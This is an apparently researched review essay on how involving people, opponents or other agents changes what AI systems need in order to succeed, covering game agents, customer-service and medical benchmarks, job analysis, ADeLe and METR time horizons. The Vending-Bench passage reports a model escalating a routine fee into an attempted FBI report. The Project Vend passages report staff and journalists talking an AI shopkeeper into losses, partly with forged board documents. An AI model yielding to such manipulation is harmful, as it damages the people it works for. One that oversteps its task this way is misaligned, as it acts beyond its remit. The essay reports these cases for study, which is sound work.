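If adding people to a task makes it more demanding, a system that does well alone should do worse once people are involved. Researchers have tested this by keeping the task the same and changing who else takes part. Performance usually drops, sometimes by a lot. But adding a person changes several things at once. The system may have less information, have to explain itself, meet people who want to trick it, or have to keep going for longer. Only some of the experiments separate these causes.

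### Adding other programs

*On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments* (Insa-Cabrera, Benacloch-Ayuso and Hernández-Orallo, 2012) describes an early experiment that used programs instead of people. It put several programs together in an intelligence test designed for one program at a time.

The test takes place in a world of nine connected cells. A character called Good leaves rewards in the cells it visits, and another called Evil leaves penalties. Scores run from −1 to 1, and a program that moves at random averages 0 when it is alone. A simple program that follows Good whenever Good is in a neighbouring cell scored slightly above 0.5. Three programs that learned by trial and error came close to that score after 10,000 steps.

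The researchers then put six programs in the same world: the three learners, the follower, a random program, and an "oracle" that knew where Good would go next. The learners now did no better than chance. They still scored below 0.02 after the researchers removed the oracle and the follower, so competition from those two wasn't the reason. When the researchers also removed the random program and allowed 100,000 steps, two of the learners got close to 0.2 and the third reached about 0.1. Some of the remaining shortfall was unavoidable because the three had to share the rewards.

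The most likely cause is the number of situations, because each learner kept a separate record for every arrangement of the cells it saw. Another program can be in any of nine cells, so five other programs can multiply the number of arrangements by $9^5 = 59{,}049$. A learner that could generalise from one arrangement to another might have coped much better. The experiment therefore shows that other programs can ruin a program's performance even when they have no intelligence, which makes it weak evidence about people in particular. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo (2014) later made the same point in *Definition and properties to assess multi-agent environments as social intelligence tests*: the presence of other agents doesn't by itself make a test social, and much depends on what those agents can do.

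### Partners with different habits

In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) paired programs with real people in a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The cooks put onions in a pot, wait for the soup, serve it, and get a joint score. Programs trained by self-play worked very well with copies of themselves but much less well with people. A program trained with an imitation of human players, based on recorded games, did better with people than the self-play programs did.

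The self-play programs could cook, but they relied on conventions that only their copies shared, perhaps about which way to walk round a counter. In 2021, Strouse and colleagues trained a program without human data, using many different self-play partners, including early versions that still played badly. It did better with people than a program trained with an imitation of human players. Much of the problem in Overcooked therefore came from training with only one kind of partner.

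The board game Diplomacy shows how much the number of players can matter. Seven players each control a European power before the First World War. They write their orders in secret, reveal them together, and can form and break alliances. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained a program called DORA by self-play on versions of the game without messages. In a two-player version, where minimax play is safe, it reached a superhuman level. In the seven-player version, its style didn't fit with that of programs that had learned from human games. A lone DORA playing against six of those programs won less than an equal share of the points, and so did one of those programs playing against six DORAs. Success therefore depended on the style of play the other players were used to.

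Later programs planned ahead while staying close to how people play. In a 200-game tournament with 62 people in 2022, two of these programs had higher average scores than any other participant who played more than two games. The full game also lets players send each other private messages. Meta built Cicero to play this version and described it later in 2022 in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models with strategic reasoning*. One part of Cicero used the board and the conversations to predict what the other players would do and choose its own moves. A language model trained on messages from about 40,000 human games then wrote messages to fit this plan. In 40 online games with 82 people, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game.

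Much of Cicero's success may have come from tactics rather than social skill. Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, ran two dozen more games between Cicero and people. Cicero consistently outplayed its opponents but was limited at persuading and deceiving them. A system can therefore win a game against people partly by being very good at the parts of the game that don't depend on them.

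### Customer service with and without a customer

Language models let researchers run the same task with and without somebody to talk to. Because real people are expensive, most of these tests use a *simulated user*, a program that plays the part of a person. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) includes such a test, built around mobile phone problems. Most of the team worked at Sierra, a company that makes customer-service agents. A customer might have no mobile data because airplane mode is on, roaming is off, or both. The agent can change the customer's account but can't touch the phone, so it has to tell the customer what to check and which settings to change.

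Each model attempted 114 of these tasks four times. With a simulated customer, OpenAI's GPT‑4.1 solved 34% and its o4-mini solved 42%. In another version without a customer, the model received a written summary of the problem and operated the phone itself. GPT‑4.1 did 18 percentage points better that way, and o4-mini 25 points better.

Mistakes by the simulated customer explain only a little of this. Reviewers read 50 conversations and found three in which the customer had made the task impossible. Missing information is a more likely cause, because the written summary gave the agent details it would otherwise have had to ask for. Having to guide someone through each step is another. The experiment changed both at once, so its results don't show how much each contributed.

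A third version kept the customer but gave the model the full list of actions needed. Both models did better, especially o4-mini, so working out the solution had been part of the difficulty too. Agents also tended to do better when the customer was a patient 41-year-old office administrator than when the customer was a 64-year-old retired librarian who knew little about phones.

Long tasks were hard for both models even without a customer. With a customer, both models failed almost every task that needed more than seven actions. Removing the customer raised the success rate by 30 to 40 percentage points on short tasks but by less than 20 on long ones.

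These scores are now well out of date. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reports that GPT‑5.5 solved 98.0% of the phone tasks, with GPT‑4.1 playing the customer. Since no model can score above 100% alone, the simulated customer can have lowered GPT‑5.5's score by two points at most. In March 2026, Sierra corrected some tasks in its older tests, so scores from different years may not be strictly comparable, but corrections are unlikely to explain an improvement this large.

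GPT‑5.5 does much worse on a newer test in which the agent has to find what it needs in a large collection of company documents. Sierra reports that it scored 37.4%, the highest of any model Sierra had tested. When the test came out, the best score was only about 40% even with the right documents supplied, so finding them isn't the only difficulty. Both tests have a simulated customer, so the second is probably much harder because of the amount of material and the rules in it.

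Another test changes how the customer communicates. Sierra's *𝜏-voice* has 278 tasks that agents can do either by text or by telephone, with the same tools and scoring. The best text models solve about 85% of them. The best voice model solved 30% in August 2025 and 67% in April 2026. The voice and text models are different systems, so the gap may partly reflect weaker reasoning in the voice models. The biggest improvement came from a voice model that could reason before it spoke. But every voice model in an earlier comparison did worse when the researchers added background noise, varied accents and interruptions to the same calls. Those drops must come from communication, because the task and the model stayed the same.

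### Replacing simulated customers with real ones

Real customers may be harder to serve than simulated ones. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, recruited 451 people to replace the simulated customer in 165 airline and shopping tasks from an older Sierra test. The people followed written instructions describing what their customer wanted. The agent, GPT‑5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with human customers. It did better with most of the general-purpose language models that played the same customers, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable one.

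The simulated customers tended to give all the relevant details at the start, including names and order numbers, while people often began with a vague request. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of those from GPT‑4o, one of the simulators. GPT‑4o was polite in 49% of its messages, and people were in 15% of theirs. When something went wrong, people were more likely to complain, while simulators more often tried a different approach. Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulators leave out much of the ambiguity and impatience that make customer service difficult.

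Some of the 14-point gap may be an artifact of the scoring, which checked whether the company's database ended up in exactly the expected state. If a person misread the instructions or settled for a different flight, a good conversation could be scored as a failure. People considered 70.6% of the conversations that scored as failures to be successes, and a third of those that scored as successes to be failures or only partly successful. The agent's score with people is therefore a poor guide to whether they got what they wanted.

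Using a more capable model as the customer didn't reliably make the simulation more realistic. Four models trained to imitate users or sound human were no better. The agent failed more often with them than with real people, apparently because these models followed their own instructions poorly. GPT‑5.5 scored 98.0% on the phone tasks with simulated customers, so its score with real ones could be a good deal lower.

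### How medical advice gets lost

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested medical advice in all three conditions: models alone, with simulated patients, and with real people. The study gave 1,298 people in the UK written descriptions of medical problems and asked them to imagine having the symptoms. They had to choose a level of care, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and name the medical conditions they thought were relevant. Doctors had agreed on the right answers beforehand.

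The researchers randomly assigned people either to consult one of three language models or to use whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted website. The researchers also gave the descriptions directly to the models, and to simulated patients who could consult the models.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
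| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients with a model | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Real people with a model | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People with access to a model chose the right level of care about as often as people without one. They were less likely to name a relevant condition, even though the model could nearly always name one.

The conversations show two points where answers were lost. When the models talked to people, they mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of cases, averaged over the three models, which is 26 percentage points lower than when they read the whole description. One cause was that people left out information. They had the full description but had to decide what to pass on, and in 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers examined closely, the first message omitted something important.

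The rest of the drop, at least 34 points, occurred because many people left a relevant condition out of their answers after a model had mentioned it. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were correct, and didn't make clear which ones to trust. Of the conditions people listed in their answers, 39% were correct, so people were only slightly better than the models at telling good suggestions from bad ones.

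Small differences in wording could also change the advice. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar messages. The model told one of them to get emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. The study involved almost no deliberate manipulation, although one person seems to have withheld information to test the model.

The simulated patients were a poor substitute for people. For a given model and medical problem, ten simulated patients nearly always chose the same care, or at least were all right or all wrong, while real people's choices varied. How often simulated patients named a relevant condition did not predict which problems real people would find hard.

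The study used GPT‑4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ in the autumn of 2024, and newer models might ask better questions. Bean and colleagues think it is unclear whether better medical knowledge would help real users or just widen the gap. Their results still support the idea that adding people to a task can change the abilities it requires. A model can pass a medical exam without being able to find out what a patient has left unsaid or check that the patient has understood.

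### A simulated business and a real shop

In February 2025, the company Andon Labs published Vending-Bench, a simulated business in which a language model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine. The model finds products, emails simulated suppliers, sets prices and pays a daily fee. A formula calculates sales from prices, the weather, the day of the week and other factors, so the simulated customers can't try to get a better deal than they should, as customers in a real shop sometimes do.

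Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with about $2,200 on average, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. But every model had some runs that went badly wrong, even though nobody was trying to mislead it. In one, Claude decided that the daily fee was a financial crime and tried to report it to the FBI. These failures didn't coincide with the model's context window filling up, so a shortage of memory doesn't seem to explain them. The length of the task probably made them more likely, since a small misunderstanding had time to grow.

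In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs then set up a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, which Claude 3.7 Sonnet ran for about a month in spring 2025. The model had roughly tripled its money on average in Vending-Bench, but in the shop it started with about $1,000 and ended with less than $800. Staff talked it into discounts and free items, and when they started asking for tungsten cubes as a joke, it stocked them and sold them at a loss.

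Claude also made mistakes without being manipulated. It failed to take an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs about $15 online. For a while it told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist. Anthropic suspected that Claude gave discounts too easily because its training had made it eager to help. If so, the customers exposed an unsuitable habit as well as a lack of ability.

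By December 2025, newer models, better record-keeping and a second model acting as manager had made the shop mostly profitable. But journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* persuaded the model running a similar machine in their newsroom to give away most of its stock, partly by showing it forged documents from a supposed board of directors. The machine ended up more than $1,000 in debt.

Simulated dishonesty has so far been easier to deal with. A second version of Vending-Bench, from November 2025, included suppliers who overcharge or don't deliver. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into about $8,000 on average over a simulated year. The simulated and real businesses are only loosely comparable. The real shops took special orders and had other complications, and each ran only once, so luck may have affected the results. But the length of the task can't explain why the model lost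 money in Anthropic's office, because it ran that shop for a month, which is much shorter than a typical run of the simulation.

### Opponents who look for weaknesses

The journalists had time to try one trick after another until something worked. An opponent who can do this is dangerous even in Go, which involves no language and no hidden information. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program that beats KataGo mainly with one trick. It lets KataGo surround a small group of stones with a ring of its own, then surrounds that ring from outside. KataGo does not detect the danger to the ring until it is too late to save it.

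People can also learn the trick. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, used it without a computer's help and won 14 of 15 games against a top Go program. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng and colleagues tried three ways to fix the weakness, including training on examples of the attack. Some stopped the original attack, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with variations on the same idea.

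Ordinary opponents hadn't revealed KataGo's poor understanding of stones that form a ring because they were trying to play good Go, and KataGo is better at that than they are. An opponent who adapts to a system can therefore demand more of it without any change in the rules. But understanding these rings is still knowledge of Go. The attacks show that adaptive opponents can raise the level of skill a task requires, but not that the task requires a wider range of abilities.

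### When AI is better with people than people are

AI does very well at some tasks that consist almost entirely of dealing with people. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

This is likely because a language model can produce relevant facts and arguments faster than any person. In an earlier study of almost 77,000 people, Hackenburg and colleagues found that models were most persuasive when they filled their messages with factual claims, and that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Persuading people this way may depend more on broad knowledge than on a deep understanding of the listener.

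Persuasion is also less demanding than many other kinds of work with people. A conversation about a donation has one purpose, and the result is clear as soon as it ends. An AI shopkeeper has to remember what it promised last week and recognise when a customer is trying to persuade it.

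## How the capability that a task requires is estimated

An experiment can show that a system fails at a task without showing which abilities it lacks, and many tasks are too slow, expensive or dangerous to test experimentally. Researchers therefore also estimate what a task requires in other ways. Psychologists study people who do the task for a living. AI researchers rate the task's demands, time a skilled person doing it, or check whether systems that do well at it also do well at other tasks.

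### Job analysis

For decades, the US Department of Labor described jobs in its *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*. Analysts observed and interviewed workers, then gave each job three ratings for the complexity of its work with data, people and things. Lower numbers meant more complex work. The people scale in the last edition, from 1991, runs from 0 to 8: mentoring, negotiating, instructing, supervising, diverting (amusing people), persuading, speaking or signalling, serving, and taking instructions or helping.

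| Job | Data | People | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| City manager | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Mathematician | 0 | 6 | 7 |
| Hotel clerk | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| Taxi driver | 4 | 6 | 3 |

The ratings fit the idea that managing a city is complex largely because of the people involved. But the people scale is crude. Mathematicians, hotel clerks and taxi drivers all get a 6, although only the clerks regularly have to calm angry guests. Entertainers rank above salespeople because the scale places diverting above persuading. The dictionary's editors warned that the scale's order was somewhat arbitrary.

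The ratings also depend on what analysts notice. In the 1965 edition, nursery school teachers and foster mothers were rated 7 on the "people" scale, which meant "serving". Mary Witt and Patricia Naherny criticised such ratings in 1975 for undervaluing work that women usually did. In the late 1990s, the department replaced the dictionary with O*NET, an online database that rates occupations on 52 abilities, from oral comprehension to finger dexterity. O*NET shows the breadth of abilities used in an occupation much better, but it still describes how people do the work.

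### Intelligence and job performance

Another approach is to ask how much a worker's general mental ability, which is roughly what intelligence tests measure, matters in different jobs. The psychologist John Hunter analysed data on more than 32,000 workers in 515 jobs and sorted the jobs into five levels of complexity. Frank Schmidt and Hunter reported these correlations between test scores and job performance in a well-known review in 1998:

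| Type of job | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Professional and managerial | 0.58 |
| Complex technical | 0.56 |
| Medium complexity | 0.51 |
| Semi-skilled | 0.40 |
| Unskilled | 0.23 |

A correlation of 0.58 means that someone who scores one standard deviation above average on the test should perform 0.58 standard deviations above average at work. Schmidt and Hunter reported that a standard deviation in output was about 48% of average output for managers and professionals, compared with 19% for unskilled and semi-skilled workers. By these figures, a manager with that test score would produce about 28% more than the average manager, but an unskilled worker with the same score only about 4% more than the average unskilled worker.

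This looks like good evidence that complex work needs more general ability. However, Hunter formed his groups from the dictionary's ratings for data and things and left out its ratings for people, so his results can't show that dealing with people makes general ability more valuable.

The correlations are also probably too high. Researchers adjust the raw figures upwards to correct for two things that lower them. Supervisors' ratings are an unreliable measure of performance, and employees' test scores vary less than applicants' because employers don't hire everyone who applies. If employees' scores are two thirds as spread out as applicants', a correlation of 0.50 among applicants would be about 0.36 among employees.

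The second adjustment makes sense when an employer used the test to choose whom to hire. But many of the studies tested people who already had the job and had been chosen in other ways, so the range of their scores was probably less restricted. In *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) argued that earlier reviews had adjusted too much for this restriction, and lowered the overall estimate from 0.51 to 0.31. In a later review of studies from this century, Sackett and colleagues estimated it at about 0.22.

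Cucina (2023) disputes the change, arguing that a lower figure leads to several paradoxes. SIOP, the professional society for psychologists who study work, points out in *Is cognitive ability the best predictor of job performance* that if the new estimates are right, structured interviews may predict performance better than intelligence tests. In a structured interview, every applicant answers the same questions. The difference between simple and complex jobs could remain after the correction, since the same overadjustment may have raised all five of Hunter's figures. But general ability would then explain much less of the difference between good and bad managers.

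### Why chess and leadership look alike

The correlation between intelligence and performance at a task doesn't measure how much intelligence the task requires. If it did, chess and leadership would require about the same amount. Alexander Burgoyne and colleagues combined 19 studies of chess players in 2016 and found an average correlation of 0.24 between chess skill and several kinds of cognitive ability. Timothy Judge, Amy Colbert and Remus Ilies combined 151 samples in 2004 and found a correlation of 0.21 between intelligence and leadership, or 0.27 after adjusting for the narrower range of intelligence among leaders.

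But a correlation among people only reflects abilities in which people differ. If every runner in a marathon has two legs, the number of legs won't correlate with finishing times, even though runners need legs. Almost everyone who might lead a team can hold a conversation, recognise when a colleague is upset and remember what happened yesterday. These abilities explain little of the difference between good and bad leaders, but a machine that lacked them would probably fail at leading a team. Correlations among people therefore understate what an agent needs in order to lead.

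The people in a study may also be too alike in abilities that vary among people in general. In the chess studies, the correlation between skill and fluid reasoning (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) was 0.32 among unranked players but only 0.14 among ranked ones. Weaker reasoners may have given up chess before being ranked, or years of practice may matter more among ranked players.

The correlation between intelligence and chess skill can also overstate how much general intelligence chess requires. People use general reasoning to learn the game, but AlphaZero learned it even though it couldn't take an intelligence test. The correlation of 0.24 in people therefore doesn't show that every player needs some general intelligence.

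Another problem with the leadership figure is that it depends on how intelligence was measured. Studies that used other people's impressions found a stronger relationship with leadership than studies that used written tests. Seeming intelligent may help a person to be accepted as a leader, whether or not it helps them to lead.

### Rating what a task demands

Researchers can judge what a task demands by examining the task itself instead of studying differences between workers. In *AI and jobs*, a review of research on AI and employment, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) use a simple version of this method. They rate tasks on how much knowledge they need, how clear the goal is, how much their parts depend on each other, and how much a worker has to know about the context. They class a task as complex if it scores high on at least three of these four criteria. Translating a leaflet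 would probably be simple, while reorganising a hospital department would be complex. More than 70% of the experiments they reviewed used simple tasks, so there is relatively little evidence about AI in complex work.

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* uses a much more detailed method called ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"). It has 18 scales, most of which run from 0 (no demand) to 5+ (very high demand). Eleven cover capabilities such as logical reasoning and understanding text, five cover knowledge, and two cover how unusual a question is and how long it takes to answer.

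Each scale comes with examples. On the scale for modelling other minds, solving a sudoku alone is level 0, and copying the buttons someone presses on a vending machine is level 1. Realising that a colleague who keeps checking their watch wants to leave a meeting is level 3. Leading a negotiation between several parties who have different beliefs about each other's intentions is level 5+.

The researchers had GPT‑4o rate what 16,108 questions from 20 existing tests require. On a sample of questions, its ratings agreed well with those that five people settled on, averaging 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement. But people and the model could share the same wrong idea of what a question requires.

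The same scales describe a system's abilities. To measure a model's knowledge of natural science, for example, the researchers grouped questions by how much of this knowledge they demanded, leaving out any that demanded a higher level of another ability. They then found the level at which the model would get half the questions right. For Llama‑3.1‑405B, a large language model from Meta, this level was 4.3. Adding hard questions to the test would lower an ordinary score but would not change this measure.

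Comparing the two profiles helps predict whether a system will succeed at a task. Suppose a system's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a task's demands are 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system will probably fail because the task demands 4 on the second scale and the system has only 2, and its high score on the third scale doesn't make up for that shortfall.

For more precise predictions, the researchers trained a small statistical model for each of 15 language models to estimate the language model's chance of success from a question's demands. Given one question the language model had answered correctly and one it had got wrong, the statistical model gave the first a higher chance of success about 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure fell to 81% for kinds of task that weren't in the training data, and to 75% when whole tests were left out of it.

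Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the version published in *Nature* in 2026, reports about 88% accuracy in predicting whether models such as GPT‑4o will succeed. This is less impressive than it sounds, because GPT‑4o answered 71% of the questions in the original set correctly, so predicting success every time would have been 71% accurate on that set.

### A Go move and a negotiation

The table below applies some of the scales to a difficult move in a professional game of Go and to a negotiation in which three companies divide the cost of a shared warehouse. The table is an illustration, not a result from the study.

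| Scale | Go move | Negotiation |
|---|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 5+ | 3 |
| Spatial reasoning | 4 | 0 |
| Learning and abstraction | 4 | 4 |
| Quantitative reasoning | 2 | 3 |
| Judging what one knows | 3 | 4 |
| Understanding language | 0 | 4 |
| Expressing ideas in language | 0 | 4 |
| Modelling other minds | 0 | 5+ |
| Applied knowledge, such as business and law | 0 | 3 |
| Everyday knowledge | 0 | 3 |

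Two of the ratings have close parallels in the published instructions. Leading a negotiation between several parties is an example of level 5+ for modelling other minds, and learning Go after chess and its Chinese relative xiangqi is an example of level 4 for learning and abstraction. The other ratings are more open to dispute. For instance, someone might give the Go move a 3 for modelling other minds because they imagine the player guessing the opponent's plans, although a player with a perfect minimax strategy wouldn't need to guess.

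The negotiation is rated level 3 or higher on nine of the ten scales, compared with four for the Go move. This count comes closer to measuring breadth than any of the other methods. But some scales overlap, so nine high ratings don't necessarily mean that the task requires nine separate abilities. In the 16,108 questions, for example, the demand for learning and abstraction correlated above 0.8 with two other demands.

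A more basic problem with treating the ratings as requirements is that a demand profile only describes what a task needs from a system that solves it roughly as a person or a language model would. Other designs may need much less. AlphaZero can't read, so it would fail every question in ADeLe's test, and we would predict from its ability profile that it couldn't find a good Go move. But it can, because it finds moves differently from a person or a language model.

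The predictions are also least reliable for tasks in which other people matter most. Only about 300 questions helped measure the ability to model other minds, and the researchers advise caution about those results. The questions were also written, and a model that correctly explains why a negotiator is bluffing might still give in when the negotiator raises their voice.

### How long a task takes people

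One of ADeLe's scales measures how long a competent person needs to answer, but the researchers treat this as separate from ability. Ten simple sums take longer than one and leave more room for mistakes, yet they don't need more advanced mathematics. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, instead uses human working time as its main measure.

METR gives people with relevant skills a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. AI systems then attempt the same tasks. A system's *time horizon* is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. METR finds it by fitting a curve that can be written as

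$$P = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^k}.$$

Here $P$ is the chance of success, $t$ is how long the task takes people, $h$ is the time horizon, and $k$ measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR's 2025 paper on the method, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour and succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 15 minutes. These estimates fit a $k$ of about 1, at which the model would have a 20% chance of success on four-hour tasks and 11% on eight-hour ones.

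Horizons have grown very quickly since then. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gave an early version of Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of "at least 16 hours" in May 2026. Only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take people that long, so one extra success among them changes the success rate on them by 20 percentage points. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable. The figure shows that the model can often do very long tasks of the kinds METR tests, but not how much longer the tasks could get before it started to fail.

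The result also depends on whose time is measured. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to solve some real problems from METR's own software as the staff who maintained it. A task could therefore count as one hour or ten, depending on whether the person already knew the code. The people whose times METR uses usually have the right skills but little knowledge of the particular task, so the horizon better reflects what a new contractor could do in that time than what an experienced employee could.

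### Messy tasks

Real work is often less tidy than a test. To see how much this mattered, METR rated its longer tasks on 16 *messiness* factors, giving a task one point for each factor it had. The factors include whether a mistake is impossible to undo, whether the situation changes during the task, and whether the worker has to find out what information is needed.

Two of the factors often involve other agents. One is whether the task requires coordination in real time, as when two people carry a heavy sofa down a staircase. The other is whether something in the environment will exploit poor choices, as a chess opponent does. Real-time coordination can also involve machines, so a high score on that factor doesn't always mean that a task involves people.

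The average messiness score was 3.2 out of 16, and no task scored above 8. METR estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. AI systems did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones that took people equally long, but they improved at a similar rate on both.

The time horizon probably overstates how long a system can work successfully on tasks messier than those in the test. The messiness score can't be used to calculate by how much, because each factor counts the same whether it is mild or severe. A task that requires two people to agree on a meeting time gets the same point for coordination as one that requires a hundred people to land aircraft safely.

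Even a perfectly measured time horizon wouldn't show how many kinds of work a system can do. In Japan's longest Go title matches, each player has eight hours to think. If METR tested only Go, a strong Go program would have a horizon of many hours, even though it couldn't do anything else. Longer tasks often include more kinds of work, but someone can spend a week checking one column of figures, while a receptionist may deal with a billing error, a lost child and a request for a vegetarian restaurant in ten minutes.

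### Correlations across tasks

Researchers can find out whether an ability is general by testing many systems on many tasks. If the systems that do well at one task usually do well at the others, the tasks may require the same ability. Psychologists have found this pattern in people for over a century.

Suppose three programs each play chess, solve mazes and answer quiz questions. If they rank in the same order on every task, the correlations between tasks will be high. If instead each program specialises in a different task, scoring 90 on it and 20 on the other two, the correlation between every pair of tasks is −0.5. Both groups could have the same average score, so an average alone can't distinguish generalists from specialists.

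In *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns*, Hernández-Orallo (2019) analysed the scores of 23 programs from a video game competition meant to encourage general ability. He treated each of the five levels in 49 games as a separate task, giving 245 tasks. The average correlation between two tasks was only 0.106, and a single shared factor explained 22% of the variation in scores. The programs therefore seem to have been largely specialised, even though the competition used games they hadn't seen before.

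For comparison, in an early study of people, the psychologist Charles Spearman found an average correlation of 0.47 among tests taken by a group of normal ability. The difference may be a little smaller than it looks. There were some game levels that no program solved, so Hernández-Orallo added tiny random numbers to the results so that correlations could be calculated. The correlations for those levels were mostly noise, which would pull the average towards zero.

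He also tested small, randomly generated programs in 256 simple artificial environments. At first, a shared factor explained 16% of the variation, but a program could do well in many environments just by filling them with 1s. When he changed half of the trials to reward 0s instead, and let the programs see their rewards, the shared factor explained only 1%. Much of the apparent general ability was probably this trick. A correlation across tasks is good evidence of generality only if the tasks vary in what they reward, as well as in appearance.

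The results also depend on which systems are in the group. Unlike the game programs, the language models in Krakauer's study shared one dominant factor, but other studies of language models have found different numbers of factors. According to *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Burnell and colleagues found three, which they interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling, while Ilić and colleagues found only one. Adding a few unusual models could change the number.

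A high correlation doesn't mean that any particular system is general in a useful sense. Programs that do everything badly, but to different degrees, can also produce a high correlation. Checking whether a single system's scores are consistent isn't enough either. Hernández-Orallo gives the example of one system that scores 3, 3, 2 and 3 on four tasks and another that scores 6, 6, 4 and 6. The second has four times the variance, but only because all its scores are twice as high. And if each task can only be passed or failed, the variance depends entirely on the average and adds no information.

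A collection of narrow systems may also do well across many tasks if something passes each task to the right system. Correlations can't easily distinguish such a collection from a single general ability.

The most useful way to judge whether a single task requires general ability is to check whether any system does well at it while doing badly at everything else. One such system is enough to show that the task doesn't require general ability, as AlphaZero does for Go. But if nobody has built such a system for a task, that doesn't prove that nobody could. Hernández-Orallo notes that when researchers work on a hard problem such as Go or self-driving cars, they tend to produce a very specialised system. He therefore suggests encouraging generality with a wide range of simple tasks before making them harder.

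### Tasks that nobody has run as a test

Suppose a coastal city wants to know whether an AI system could run an evacuation before a hurricane. The city can't create hurricanes to test how many people the system would get out.

A job analyst could ask emergency managers what they did in past evacuations. They would probably mention reading forecasts, finding buses, arguing with neighbouring towns about shelters and persuading people to leave their pets or bring them. Their answers would give the analyst a good idea of how varied the work is. But they might not mention understanding a frightened caller over a bad line, because everyone they have worked with could do that. And the analyst would have nobody to ask if the city wanted something no person had ever done, such as directing every car individually.

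ADeLe could rate the task from a written description, even if nobody had attempted it. The ratings might reveal an obvious gap in a system's abilities, such as weakness at modelling other minds. A confident prediction of success would be much less trustworthy, because the method became less accurate even when it was applied to a different set of written questions. Its scales also don't directly measure whether a system can keep working for three days, or decide in time when its planned road is flooded.

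Measuring how long the work takes is even harder. An evacuation may last three days because the storm takes that long to arrive, and a hundred people may work on it together. Its length could reasonably be given as three days or three hundred person-days. Knowing a system's time horizon on software tasks wouldn't tell us which figure to compare that horizon with, or whether the system could persuade anyone to evacuate.

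Correlations can't help until several systems have attempted something similar. The city could test the systems on simulated evacuations and on separate parts of the task, such as planning routes and answering calls. If the same systems did best on every test, they would probably be the best choices for a real hurricane too. But even the best system might not be good enough. If none of them could tell when a caller was too scared to admit that they couldn't walk, the correlations wouldn't reveal this weakness, because every system would share it.

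## Whether AI has mastered tasks in order of their complexity

If a more complex environment requires more capability, AI should have mastered simple environments before complex ones. The history of game-playing programs fits this order fairly well. Driverless taxis and language models are harder to fit, because data and quick feedback have also affected how soon AI mastered a task.

### From draughts to Diplomacy

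| Game | Milestone | What the game added | Human data and special engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draughts | 1994: Chinook became world champion | About $5 \times 10^{20}$ positions | Hand-tuned rules for judging positions, an opening library, a database of endgames |
| Chess | 1997: Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov | Far more positions, roughly $10^{45}$ | Custom chips, expert advice, many human games |
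| Go | 2016: AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol | About $10^{170}$ positions, and no simple way to judge who is ahead | Tens of thousands of human games, some hand-made features |
| Poker (two players, no betting limit) | 2017: Libratus beat four professionals | Hidden cards and chance | No human games, but methods designed for hidden information and a supercomputer |
| StarCraft II | 2019: AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of players | Play in real time, with a vast choice of moves | 971,000 human games, then self-play among many programs |
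| Diplomacy | 2022: Cicero ranked in the top 10% | Seven players who negotiate in ordinary language | About 40,000 human games, with separate parts for planning and writing |

The later games are generally more complex, and the programs' results in them were less decisive. Libratus finished $1.7 million ahead after 20 days, while AlphaStar could still lose to top professionals. (Chinook's title came with some luck, since the champion, Marion Tinsley, fell ill and withdrew after six draws.)

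The need for human data didn't rise steadily with complexity. Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018) recounts that Arthur Samuel's draughts program learned partly by self-play in the 1950s. AlphaGo learned from human games, but its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from the rules alone and beat it 100–0. AlphaStar began with human games because random play almost never produces a sensible strategy in StarCraft. Cicero needed human games to learn how people play and talk.

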